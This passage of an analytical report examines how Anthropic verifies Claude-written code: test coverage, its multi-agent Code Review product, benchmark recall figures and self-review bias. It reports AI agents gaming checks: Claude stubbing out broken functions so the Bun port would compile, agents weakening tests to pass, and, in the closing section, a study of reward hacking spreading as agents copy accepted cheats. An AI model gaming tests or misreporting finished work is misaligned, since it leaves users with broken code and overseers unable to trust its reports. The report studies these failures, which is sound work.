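Most products have fewer tests than Bun. When the interviewer swyx asked whether Claude could port something like Instagram, Krieger was unsure whether that would be easier or harder. He suggested that engineers guide the port with records of how the product behaves in production, like those from a tool Instagram once built to record the types of data its functions received. He thought the hardest part would be finding a piece of the system to convert first, so that engineers wouldn't have to replace everything overnight.

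Comparison with the original also has limits. A faithful port copies old mistakes, and Claude carried over at least one error in how Bun's Zig code handled file names. Sometimes the new version behaves differently because it is better. One Bun test was written to pass only if reading a very deeply nested file caused an error, but the Rust version used less memory and read the file successfully. Someone had to decide that the test was out of date.

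Line count is therefore a poor guide to how hard a change is to verify. Sumner had more reason to trust a million translated lines than a Labs engineer would have to trust 2,500 lines of a new product whose only tests Claude had just written.

### Would maintainers merge code that passes the tests?

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and a program grades each solution by running tests.

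METR paid four maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 AI pull requests without telling them who or what had written each one. Five models, four of them versions of Claude, had produced the changes. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the pull requests and failed the other 31, which METR included to find out whether the tests often rejected good code. The tests had rejected good code for only one of the 27 problems involved.

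The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests. Without it, the gap was about 35 points.

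Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke existing code or did not properly fix the problem, even though they passed the tests. Shihipar thinks naming and many questions of style are becoming less important, so his team at Anthropic might merge some code that METR's maintainers rejected for its style, but presumably not code that fails to solve the problem.

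The study may also overstate the problem for current practice. Its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is older than the models behind most of Anthropic's 2026 work. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, and METR did not claim that they could not do better. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made acceptance easier. The human solutions averaged only about 17 changed lines, so the results are weak evidence about changes of 2,500 lines.

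*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark designed to measure what tests leave out. It comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 projects helped write 150 tasks and defined what a change must do before they would merge it. The grading covers correct behaviour, but also readability, unnecessary edits and the quality of the agent's own tests.

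In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on both the full set (51.8%) and the 50 hardest tasks (13.4%). Each solution gets a weighted score for quality, or zero if it breaks an essential requirement, so these percentages are not the shares of changes that maintainers would accept. Lu and colleagues also chose difficult tasks, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version that also gives zero to runs in which a model unfairly looked up a solution online.

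One FrontierCode task required every warning to be printed through a new function. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of that warning would go there.

Developers also reject working code that they do not want. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* found that agents' fixes were rejected most often for relevance problems, ahead of faulty implementation. Releasing a change to staff is a better way to find out whether people want it than adding automated tests.

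### What if Claude writes both the code and its tests?

Suppose an engineer asks for a limit of five pinned conversations, meaning five in total, and Claude takes this to mean five in each project folder. Claude writes both the code and its test with a limit of five per folder. The test passes, and it will keep passing when continuous integration runs it on later changes, even though the limit is wrong.

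Such shared mistakes can let many more faults through. Suppose ten changes each contain one fault. If the tests catch 80% of faults, two faulty changes get through. But if five of the faults are misunderstandings that Claude repeats in its tests, the tests miss all five and catch four of the other five, so six faulty changes get through instead of two.

Claude's tests may also be too weak to show whether a change works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined merged changes that agents had written to make programs faster. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code. Only 18 of the 30 changes measured produced the speed-up the study required, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower.

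Changes meant to speed up a program are unusually hard to test, because the program should still give the same results, so ordinary tests should pass both before and after the change. The agents also needed to add tests of speed, but only about one in nine of the fixes studied included one.

FrontierCode checks for weak tests by running the agent's new tests on the original code, where they should fail. Anthropic's advice to write a failing test before fixing a bug relies on the same idea. The check exposes tests that pass whatever the code does, but it doesn't reveal whether the agent misunderstood the task. For example, a mistaken test for five pins per folder would fail on the old program just as a correct test would, because that program had no pins.

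An agent can also weaken a test to make its code pass. Anthropic therefore tells customers to block Claude from editing test files while it fixes a bug, or to reject any fix that changes a test. A passing test that the agent could not rewrite proves only that the fix works in the case the test reproduces, so Anthropic overstates its value by calling it "proof the bug is gone".

The Bun project shows how an agent can satisfy a check without doing the work. At one stage, Sumner asked Claude to get all the parts of the program to compile, meaning that the Rust compiler could turn them into a runnable program. Some functions contained errors, and Claude replaced some of these with stubs, which are placeholders that compile but don't do the function's job. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions. If he hadn't, Bun's tests would probably have exposed many of the stubs, because the tests were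 written for a working program before the port began.

Engineers building a new feature have no such tests to start from, but they can write down a few expected results before Claude begins. For pins, one expected result would be that a user with five pinned conversations cannot pin a sixth in another folder. An engineer can check that sentence in seconds, and a test based on it would catch Claude's mistake.

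## How does Claude review a pull request?

Tests find only the faults that somebody thought to test for, so Anthropic also has Claude read each change and look for mistakes. At the Cisco summit in February, Krieger praised Claude as an "adversarial code reviewer", one that sets out to find fault. ITPro also quotes him calling it a "super tough grader". When he opened a pull request, Claude would list security vulnerabilities and suggest ways to restructure the code.

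On 9 March 2026, Anthropic announced Code Review, a product in which several Claude agents review each pull request. Each agent is an instance of Claude with its own instructions. Anthropic said it ran the system on nearly all its own pull requests and had used it internally for months, so Krieger may have been describing an early version. However, his reviewer checked for more kinds of problems. By default, Code Review looks for bugs that would break the software in use, and ignores formatting and missing tests. Dataconomy quotes Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code, as saying the team decided to focus "purely on logic errors" to catch the most important problems.

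In July, Wu told Willison that Code Review ran across every repository at Anthropic. But most of the published detail comes from customer documentation. Anthropic describes the product both as the system it uses internally and as "modeled on" that system, so the internal version may differ in places.

### The search for bugs

Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation lists three settings for when a review starts. Claude can review a pull request once, when the author opens it or marks it as ready. It can also review it again each time the author pushes (uploads) new commits. In the manual setting, no review starts until someone types "@claude review" in a comment.

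Several agents then examine the change at the same time, each looking for a different kind of problem. Wu put the number at five to ten in a conversation summarised by O'Reilly. Anthropic assigns more agents to large or complex changes than to trivial ones.

Another page with the same title, Anthropic's *Code Review*, describes a simpler public plugin that gives five agents different tasks. One looks for bugs, one checks the change against the project's written rules, one reads the history of the edited code, one reads comments on earlier pull requests, and one checks whether the comments in the code are still accurate.

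Boris Cherny argued on 10 March that several agents would do all this better than a single agent working through it in turn. According to a summary by Claude Code Best Practices (2026), he said that results improve roughly with the amount of text a model processes while working on a problem, and improve further when the work is spread over separate context windows. A context window is the text a model can draw on at one time, so the other agents' earlier conclusions don't influence an agent with its own window.

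The agents also read code outside the diff. Suppose Claude changes a function so that it returns pinned conversations first, but an export tool elsewhere in the project needs the conversations in date order. The diff shows the function but not the export tool. An agent that searches for everything that uses the function can find the tool and report that the change would break it. A person reviewing 2,500 lines would have to do that search for every altered function.

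### How does Claude filter out false positives?

An agent told to find bugs will report some that don't exist, so Code Review has a second step in which Claude checks each suspected bug against what the code actually does. For example, one agent might report that the program crashes when a user with no conversations opens the list. A second agent could follow the code and find that an earlier check handles empty lists, so the crash can't happen.

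Wang says that on the Claude Code team, several verifiers vote on each finding. Suppose there are three verifiers and a finding needs two votes to survive. If each verifier wrongly accepts 20% of false findings, about 10% of false findings get through. If each wrongly rejects 10% of real bugs, the vote discards about 3% of them. These figures assume that the verifiers err independently, which is doubtful when all of them are Claude.

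The verifiers' instructions also matter. A developer who writes at alexop.dev built a similar reviewer in Claude Code, and its first version confirmed all 43 findings. The developer called this "verification theater" and rewrote the verification step. In the new version, a stronger model considers each finding separately, tries to refute it, and rejects it unless the evidence holds up.

Claude then merges duplicate findings, since two agents with different tasks may report the same bug. It gives each remaining finding one of three labels. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

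| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Important | A bug to fix before merging | Unpinning a conversation deletes it |
| Nit | A minor problem that need not delay the merge | A new function breaks the project's naming rule |
| Pre-existing | A bug that was there before the change | Search already ignored archived conversations |

### What does the author see?

Code Review posts each finding as a comment on the relevant line, with a summary for the whole pull request. The author can expand a comment to read why Claude flagged the line and how it verified the problem. A table of all the findings also appears beside the continuous integration results.

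Code Review doesn't approve changes, and for customers it never blocks a merge by itself. GitHub shows its result as neutral even if it contains Important findings. A company that wants to block such merges can have its own continuous integration check the number of findings under each label. On the Claude Code team, an open finding from either the code review or the separate security review blocks the merge.

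A review that crashes or runs out of time also ends as neutral, and it doesn't restart automatically. An engineer who sees no comments therefore needs to check that the review finished before assuming Claude found nothing.

When the author pushes a fix, Claude can review the new version and close the comments that no longer apply. InfoQ reports that one of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. A reviewer that keeps finding small problems needs a rule for when to stop.

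### Time and cost

A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs customers $15 to $25. The cost rises with the size of the pull request, the complexity of the codebase and the number of suspected bugs Claude has to verify. A 2,500-line change is likely to cost more than average for all three reasons. Its review won't necessarily take proportionally longer, because the additional agents work in parallel.

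Repeated reviews can add more to the cost than a pull request's size does. If Claude reviews a pull request when it opens and again after each of five corrections, the six reviews cost $90 to $150 at the average price. Fifty reviews would cost $750 to $1,250.

Claude is still cheap compared with a person. If an engineer costs the company $100 an hour and reads 400 lines an hour, reading 2,500 lines costs $625, though the engineer would also learn the code.

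The total cost can still be large for a company that produces as much code as Anthropic. Wang reports that the number of changes merged each day into Anthropic's monorepo, the single repository that holds much of its code, rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. At the average prices customers pay, reviewing 30,000 changes once each would cost $450,000 to $750,000 a day. Anthropic presumably spends much less, since it runs its own models and small changes get a lighter review.

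Engineers can also request a deep review before they open a pull request. Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* describes a cloud service that independently reproduces every bug before reporting it. A review typically takes 5 to 10 minutes and costs $5 to $25, depending on the size of the change. By default, the service rejects changes of more than 8,000 lines or 500 files. Krieger's pull requests would fall well within these limits, but his team's 200,000-line port would need at least 25 reviews.

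### Why did Anthropic choose such a thorough reviewer?

Wu said her team chose the "heaviest, most robust version" of code review. The team plotted recall, the share of real bugs that the reviewer found, against the number of agents and the thoroughness of the review, and picked a point where recall was very high. The team must have used code with known bugs, because measuring recall requires knowing which bugs are there.

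A simple model shows what such a plot might look like. If each agent has a probability *p* of finding a particular bug, and the agents work independently, then *n* agents find it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 30%, one agent finds 30% of such bugs, five find 83% and ten find 97%. The second five agents cost as much as the first five but find only another 14% of the bugs.

Real agents are not independent, so their curve would flatten sooner. If a fifth of the bugs are of a kind that Claude never recognises, recall can't rise above 80%, however many agents look. Giving the agents different tasks should help, because they are less likely to overlook the same bugs.

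Wu said her team paid for high recall because it had found that a lot of extra robustness cost fairly little, and because it wanted a reviewer that engineers could rely on. The team had also made each pull request's author responsible for it from start to finish, including any bugs that appeared after release. Authors were no longer supposed to count on colleagues to catch their mistakes, so they needed an automated review they could trust.

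High recall usually brings more false positives. Claude Code's review command, which runs on the engineer's own machine, lets engineers choose how to balance the two. At the low and medium settings, it reports only the findings Claude is most confident about. The higher settings cover more and include some doubtful findings. Code Review has been part of Claude Ship, a set of agents for handling pull requests, since November. For the hosted product, Anthropic's *Claude Ship* lists quick, standard and deep reviews, which a company can choose separately for each repository.

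### Review policy files

Customers can change what Code Review reports by adding a file called REVIEW.md to their repository. The file contains ordinary written instructions, which every reviewing agent receives and gives priority over its default ones. Following Anthropic's advice to customers, a company with the pinned-conversation feature might write:

```
# Review policy

Important means lost data, failed logins or private data in logs.
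Naming and style are never more than a Nit.
Post three Nits at most, then give the number left over.
Ignore generated files and whatever our automatic checks cover.
Make sure each new query returns only the user's own conversations.
From the second review onwards, post Important findings only.
```

The first two instructions change the labels, so a badly named function can't appear beside a bug that deletes data. The third keeps a large change from attracting dozens of trivial comments. The fourth spares the author comments about problems that another program would have caught, and the fifth adds a check that matters particularly for this product. The last lets the review end, because it keeps a one-line correction from setting off another round of comments about style.

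Claude also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of general project instructions that Claude Code uses when it writes code. Code Review labels any new violation of those instructions as a Nit and points out when a change has made the instructions outdated. Anthropic recommends keeping REVIEW.md short because a long file weakens the rules that matter most. The local review command doesn't read REVIEW.md, so the same change can get different comments before and after the author opens the pull request.

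In a course for customers, Anthropic recommends three review passes: one for bugs, one for security, and one that compares the change with the written specification and plan. The course gives the example of a panel that shows the status of a claim on an insurer's website. The code requests the status every time the page redraws the panel. Nothing in the diff looks wrong, but the plan requires the panel to store the status because the insurer's older system can handle only 50 requests a second.

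This third pass could catch misunderstandings that Claude repeats in its own tests. If the plan for pinned conversations specified five in total, a reviewer that had read the plan could object to code that allowed five in each folder. The reviewer would have nothing to compare the code with if nobody had written the limit down.

The course also advises customers to add a correction to CLAUDE.md when a review flags the same mistake a second time. Claude Code can then avoid the mistake when it writes the code.

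### Two bugs that Code Review caught

Anthropic's first example is a one-line change to one of its own production services. It looked routine, the kind of change engineers normally approve quickly. Code Review marked it as critical because it would have broken authentication, which is how the service checks who is using it. The engineer fixed the line before merging and later said they wouldn't have caught the problem alone.

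Anthropic's announcement doesn't show the changed line and says only that the change affected a production service. O'Reilly's account of Wu's version calls it a routine authentication update. The difference affects how impressive the catch was, since a human reviewer would probably check a line more carefully if it was plainly about logging in.

The other example comes from TrueNAS, an open-source operating system for storage servers. A developer was reorganising the encryption code for ZFS, the file system TrueNAS uses, and Code Review found an older bug in neighbouring code. A type mismatch was silently wiping the cache of encryption keys at every sync.

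A type mismatch occurs when a program treats one kind of value as another. In many programming languages, the number 7 and the text "7" are different values. If a program stored its keys under numbers but looked for them under text, it would find no matches and might delete all the keys as out of date. Anthropic did not say which types were involved in TrueNAS.

Anthropic described the bug as one that a person scanning the changes wouldn't immediately go looking for. The example is a good reason to let the agents read beyond the changes, but the Claude Code team's experience with a reviewer that spent most of its effort on old code shows the drawback. Anthropic chose both examples to promote the product, so they show what Code Review can catch but not how often it does.

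### How does Anthropic maintain the reviewer?

When a change causes an incident, such as an outage, Anthropic's engineers look up the pull request and work out how Code Review could have caught the fault. They add the pull request to a test set, much as a software team adds a test for each bug it fixes. Wu told Willison that later versions of Code Review must not do worse on this set.

Before replacing the model behind the reviewer, Anthropic's engineers also run the new model on the whole test set to check that it does better than the old one. Wu gave the example of checking that Claude Fable was "strictly better" than Claude Opus 4.8.

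Engineers can also rate each Code Review comment with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Anthropic collects the ratings after the merge to tune the reviewer. The ratings show which findings were wrong or annoying, but engineers can't rate a bug that Claude missed. The incident set includes missed bugs, though only those that did enough damage for someone to investigate. A bug that quietly gives a few users the wrong answer might never show up in the ratings or the incident set.

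### How does Cloudflare's reviewer differ?

Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, built its own reviewer. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports on 131,246 reviews of 48,095 pull requests between 10 March and 9 April. The reviewer has a similar design, with specialist agents working in parallel, but Cloudflare chose a faster and cheaper review.

| | Anthropic's Code Review | Cloudflare's reviewer |
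|---|---|---|
| Agents | Five to ten, according to Wu | A coordinator and up to seven specialists |
| Models | Claude | Claude, GPT and Kimi |
| Who filters the findings | Separate verifiers | The coordinator |
| Time | 20 minutes on average | 3 minutes 39 seconds (median) |
| Average cost | $15 to $25 | $1.19 |
| Effect on the merge | None by default | Can approve or block |

Cloudflare saves money by using fewer agents on smaller changes. A change of up to ten lines gets the coordinator and one reviewer, while any change that exceeds 100 lines or touches security-sensitive files gets the full team. All of Krieger's large pull requests would therefore get the full review. Full reviews cost Cloudflare an average of $1.68, so Anthropic's price is still about nine to fifteen times as high. Part of the gap exists because Cloudflare runs Kimi on its own servers and counts it as free.

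Cloudflare also wanted fewer comments. It gives its agents lists of things to ignore, such as theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions, and the reviewer produces about 1.2 findings per review. If the reviewer blocks an urgent fix, an engineer can override it by typing "break glass" in a comment. Engineers did this on 0.6% of pull requests. The figures don't show which company's reviewer catches more bugs, because the two reviewers worked on different code.

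Every automated reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude, as paddo points out, whereas Cloudflare uses models from several companies. Models from different companies may be less likely to miss the same bugs, though Cloudflare assigns its models mainly by the difficulty of the task and uses the cheapest for documentation.

Cloudflare reports that its reviewer struggles to judge whether a change takes a system's design in the right direction. It can also miss bugs that depend on the exact timing of events, and it can't confirm that every other program that relies on the changed code has been updated. Anthropic's agents may be better at checking those programs when they are in the same repository, since the agents can search all of it. For a new Labs product, the design is likely to matter most, and the engineers may not have written down the reasons behind it.

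## How far can Claude's reviews of its own code be trusted?

Anthropic has published several encouraging figures about Code Review, most of them in the March announcement, but none measures its recall, the share of actual bugs it finds. Before Code Review, 16% of Anthropic's pull requests got substantive review comments, and afterwards 54% did.

Authors were getting more feedback, as one would expect after adding a reviewer that comments automatically, but the increase doesn't show that the comments were right or that fewer bugs reached users. Anthropic did not define "substantive" or say how many of the comments came from Claude. Human reviewers may even have commented less than before if they left the work to Code Review.

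### Are fewer than 1% of findings wrong?

Anthropic also reports that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of Code Review's findings as incorrect. This figure doesn't measure how many findings were wrong, because an engineer who disagrees with a finding can ignore it instead of marking it. Suppose Code Review posts 1,000 findings and 160 are wrong. If engineers mark one in twenty of the wrong findings, they mark eight, or 0.8% of the total, even though 16% were wrong.

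To measure the true share, someone would have to check every finding in a random sample. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* with 92 comments from four AI reviewers, including Claude Code. Two people examined each comment and judged 84% useful. The other 16% were not necessarily false, and the sample covered only six pull requests. Code Review is also designed to filter out false positives before posting, so its share of bad comments may be lower. Still, given this result, a count of complaints probably doesn't capture most of the bad comments.

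Even an accurate false-positive rate would not show the reviewer's recall, which is the share of real bugs it finds. If a change contains ten bugs and the reviewer's only finding is one of them, its false-positive rate is zero but its recall is 10%.

An AI reviewer can miss most bugs even when most of its comments are rated useful. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, on 174 pull requests, each of which had introduced a bug that developers later fixed. AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. The best of the nine systems tested found about a third. None of the nine was known to use Claude.

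### Why are there fewer findings per line in large changes?

Code Review reports more problems in large changes than in small ones, but the number of problems doesn't rise in proportion to the size of the change. The first two rows of the table are Anthropic's figures, and the others are calculated from them.

| | Under 50 lines | Over 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with findings | 31% | 84% |
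| Average findings per change | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Average findings, leaving out changes with none | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Findings per 1,000 lines | at least 10 | at most 7.5 |

The last row gives limits because Anthropic did not publish the average size of the changes in each group. For a change of 2,500 lines, 7.5 findings is 3 per 1,000 lines. At the rate for small changes, Code Review would report at least 25 findings in a change of that size.

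Code Review may miss a larger share of the bugs in large changes than in small ones. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers were less likely to find a known bug in a larger change, even after adjusting for the kind of bug and other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in size, measured on a logarithmic scale, multiplied the odds of finding the bug by 0.591, which would lower a 75% chance to 64%. Going from 25 lines to 2,500 is probably an increase of more than one standard deviation, so the drop could be larger.

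Large changes may also contain fewer bugs per line, because many of their lines can be tests, generated files or repetitive code, while a small change is often a delicate edit to a working program. Google's human reviewers left fewer comments on the largest changes, partly for this reason.

Some findings have little to do with the size of the change. Code Review can report an older bug in neighbouring code, or raise a false alarm, even when only one line has changed. Suppose small changes average 25 lines and large ones 2,500. If Code Review produced 0.43 findings per pull request regardless of size, plus 2.83 for every 1,000 lines, the averages would match Anthropic's. The difference in findings per line would then not be evidence that Code Review misses more in large changes.

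Anthropic could test these explanations by planting known bugs in changes of different sizes and comparing what share of them Code Review finds. It could also have Code Review read the same 2,500-line change whole and then in ten pieces. If it found more real bugs in the pieces, the size of the change must have caused it to miss some. It would also help to know how many findings concern newly written code, and how many lines of a typical large change are tests or generated files.

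### Would Claude have prevented past incidents?

In June, Anthropic described a retrospective test that is the closest it has come to publishing a recall figure. Anthropic found that Claude would have spotted about a third of the bugs that later caused incidents on claude.ai if it had automatically reviewed every change before release.

These bugs were probably harder to find than most, because they had all got past the checks in use at the time. Suppose engineers introduce 100 bugs, and existing tests and reviews catch 80. If Claude catches a third of the other 20, about 13 reach users instead of 20. That is a worthwhile improvement, but it doesn't show how many of the first 80 Claude would have found on its own.

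Anthropic did not say how many incidents it examined, which model it used or how many false alarms the reviews produced. A correct finding prevents an incident only if the engineer acts on it, and an engineer could overlook the important finding in a list of eight or nine.

Anthropic's staff have made much stronger claims. Boris Cherny has said that Claude catches "pretty much every bug", and Cat Wu has claimed full coverage for some files. Anthropic has not published a recall figure to support either claim.

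Cherny's claim is hard to reconcile with the retrospective test unless very few bugs had been getting past the earlier checks. Let *e* be the share of all bugs that did. If Claude misses two thirds of those, it can find at most 1 − 2*e*/3 of all bugs. If *e* is 20%, the limit is 87%. For Claude to find 95% of all bugs, *e* could be no more than 7.5%. This assumes that the bugs behind incidents were typical of those that got past the checks. A newer model might also do better than the one Anthropic tested.

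Wu's claim could be true of the bugs the team knows about. But Anthropic uses past incidents to improve Code Review, so a score on those incidents would probably overstate how well the tool finds new bugs.

### How well does Claude do in independent tests?

Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, built a benchmark called CRBugBench from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. It contains 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. In half of them, a human reviewer spotted the bug before the merge. In the other half, people found the bug after the merge, and the researchers traced it to the change that introduced it.

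An AI agent reviewed each change without being told that it contained a bug. The agent could explore the whole project, and it ranked its findings by severity. Three AI models then judged whether any of the agent's top five findings described the known bug.

| Model | Bugs people found before the merge | Bugs people found after the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
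| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |

Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, the best overall result. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%. The benchmark was designed so that half of its bugs were ones people had caught before the merge. Together, people and the best agent caught 82.1%.

The last column is the best comparison with Anthropic's retrospective test, because the bugs in it had also got past review. Opus 4.6's 36.4% is close to Anthropic's "roughly a third". If Anthropic used a model from about the same time as Opus 4.6, repeating the test with Opus 5 might catch considerably more bugs.

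Anthropic's code may be harder to review than these open-source projects, because the company keeps much of it in one large private repository. Yang and colleagues also tested four models on 800 changes from two very large company repositories, and performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects.

The researchers also didn't test Code Review, Anthropic's hosted product. They ran the models mainly in Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent, which did better than Claude Code's own review command. Code Review uses several agents, but it's not clear that this gives it an advantage. When the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol divide the work among several agents, the share it found of the bugs discovered after the merge rose from 49.0% to 55.0%, but its share of the bugs people had caught before the merge fell from 65.6%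 to 61.9%. Using several agents also cost about three and a half times as much.

Opus 5 reported a problem in the faulty file 91.9% of the time, but described the actual bug only 75% of the time. Some bugs depended on code elsewhere in the project or on how an outside library behaved.

The reviewing models could also rely too heavily on explanations of the code. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the condition was meant to do. This is a particular risk when Claude writes the code, the comments and the description, since the same misunderstanding can appear in all three.

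Zhang and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers raise the same issues as people. They turned 234 human review comments into automated tests. A coding agent then revised each change using only an AI reviewer's comments, and the researchers checked whether the new version passed. Claude Code's comments led to a pass in 32.1% of cases, the best result of the four tools. In 41.5% of cases, comments from at least one of the four led to a pass.

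A reviewer can notice a problem and still fail this benchmark's test for it. In one case, a person and Claude Code both objected to a 200-character limit on some text. The person wanted a different type of field, but Claude Code suggested a higher limit, so the revised change failed the test. The study also dates from March 2026, before the newer models in the CRBugBench table.

### Can Claude recognise finished code that is wrong?

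Claude did much worse on mistakes that AI agents had failed to notice in their own work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from the last. They collected implementations that the agents had submitted as finished but that failed hidden tests, and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Each model then reviewed 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones.

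On average, the models gave the right verdict 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Seven models, including all four Claude models (Opus 5.5 among them), accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. Three OpenAI models were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

The result may seem to contradict CRBugBench because the two studies used different bugs and scored reviews differently. People had found every bug in CRBugBench, whereas Cuadron and Gupta used only mistakes that an AI agent had missed after writing and testing the code. Many of those mistakes broke something the request had not mentioned. CRBugBench also gave credit if any of five comments matched, while Cuadron and Gupta required a decision to accept or reject.

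The decision to accept or reject a change can hide what the reviewer noticed. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong changes to Django, a framework for building websites. In 163 reviews, the model described a specific concern about how the code worked but still accepted the change. In another 106, it accepted the change without raising any concern. Rejections were usually well supported, and 216 of the 232 included a demonstration, such as an input and the output it produced. The models accepted fewer wrong changes at high effort than at low effort.

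Code Review posts comments and leaves approval to people, so an engineer may still see a concern even if it would not have led Claude to reject the change. But as in Cuadron and Gupta's test, the easier mistakes may already be gone by the time Code Review starts, because Claude normally tests its code before opening a pull request. Code Review's recall for the remaining bugs could be well below the 71.9% that Opus 5 achieved on CRBugBench.

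An outside check can help. In a separate experiment, after each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agents only that verification had failed and gave them one chance to repair the code. The average share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%. Engineers at Anthropic can provide a similar check by running the new feature themselves or writing down expected results before Claude begins.

### Does Claude overlook its own mistakes more than another model's?

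If every reviewer is Claude, they may all miss the same mistakes. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, then reviewed its own solutions and the other model's. The reviewer could rewrite a solution but not run it.

| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong solutions before review | Fixed | Correct solutions broken |
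|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 33 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 33 | 21 | 6 |

Claude fixed 79% of GPT-5.5's wrong solutions but only 30% of its own, and reviewing its own work brought no net improvement. GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Claude's errors than Claude did, so the low rate may not reflect a blind spot. The ten problems that Claude got wrong may have been the hardest. Xiang and colleagues also caution that they could not fully separate the effect of who reviewed whom from the effect of the two models' different starting scores.

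*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) offers better evidence for using a second model. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation that Claude had written. Two separate Claude reviews together found 42.7% of the errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from using a different model. The experiment was small, and planted errors may not resemble the ones Claude makes.

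Yang and colleagues found no benefit from mixing models. Combined reviews by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found slightly fewer bugs than three combined reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol alone, both among the bugs people had caught before the merge (66.8% against 68.0%) and among those they found later (52.8% against 53.6%).

One reason could be that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Song cites an earlier study of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Anthropic would probably catch some additional bugs by adding another company's model, but it should not expect the two models' errors to be independent.

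The evidence is clearer that a model should not review code in the conversation where it wrote that code. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) had models write fixes for real software problems and rate whether each fix was correct. When a model rated its fixes in a new conversation, it had a 99% chance of rating a randomly chosen correct fix above a randomly chosen wrong one. When it wrote and rated each fix in the same response, the chance fell to 89%, mainly because it gave wrong fixes higher ratings.

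The bias appeared when the code was part of the model's earlier output, but just telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. Code Review's agents start with separate contexts, so they should largely avoid this problem. An engineer who asks Claude to check its work at the end of a long coding session does not get the same protection.

### Can cheating spread between agents?

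Reviewers also need to catch code that passes its tests by cheating, for example by returning the answer a test expects instead of calculating it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents to study how such cheating spreads. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct solution could pass every test. They were instructed not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete.

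Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In one team experiment, agents could see their teammates' earlier submissions and whether the system had accepted each one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and decided whether to accept it. It approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, 59 went on to cheat themselves, although nearly all of the cheats were labeled "rejected".

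The reviewer's success is encouraging, but the reviewer had an easier job than Code Review because the programs were short and the rule against cheating was explicit. A bug in a 2,500-line change may break no stated rule. The experiment mainly shows that a reviewer can reject bad code and still fail to stop other agents from copying it.

At Anthropic, rejected code normally stays out of the shared code, though agents may still come across it in an old pull request. A shortcut that Code Review misses is a greater concern, because later agents will find it among accepted code. Agents that have already seen the shortcut may still copy it after it is removed. In Vaid's experiments, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

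Claude Opus 5.5 behaved much better. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid tested no other Claude model, and cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The result may not apply to every version of Claude or every kind of task.

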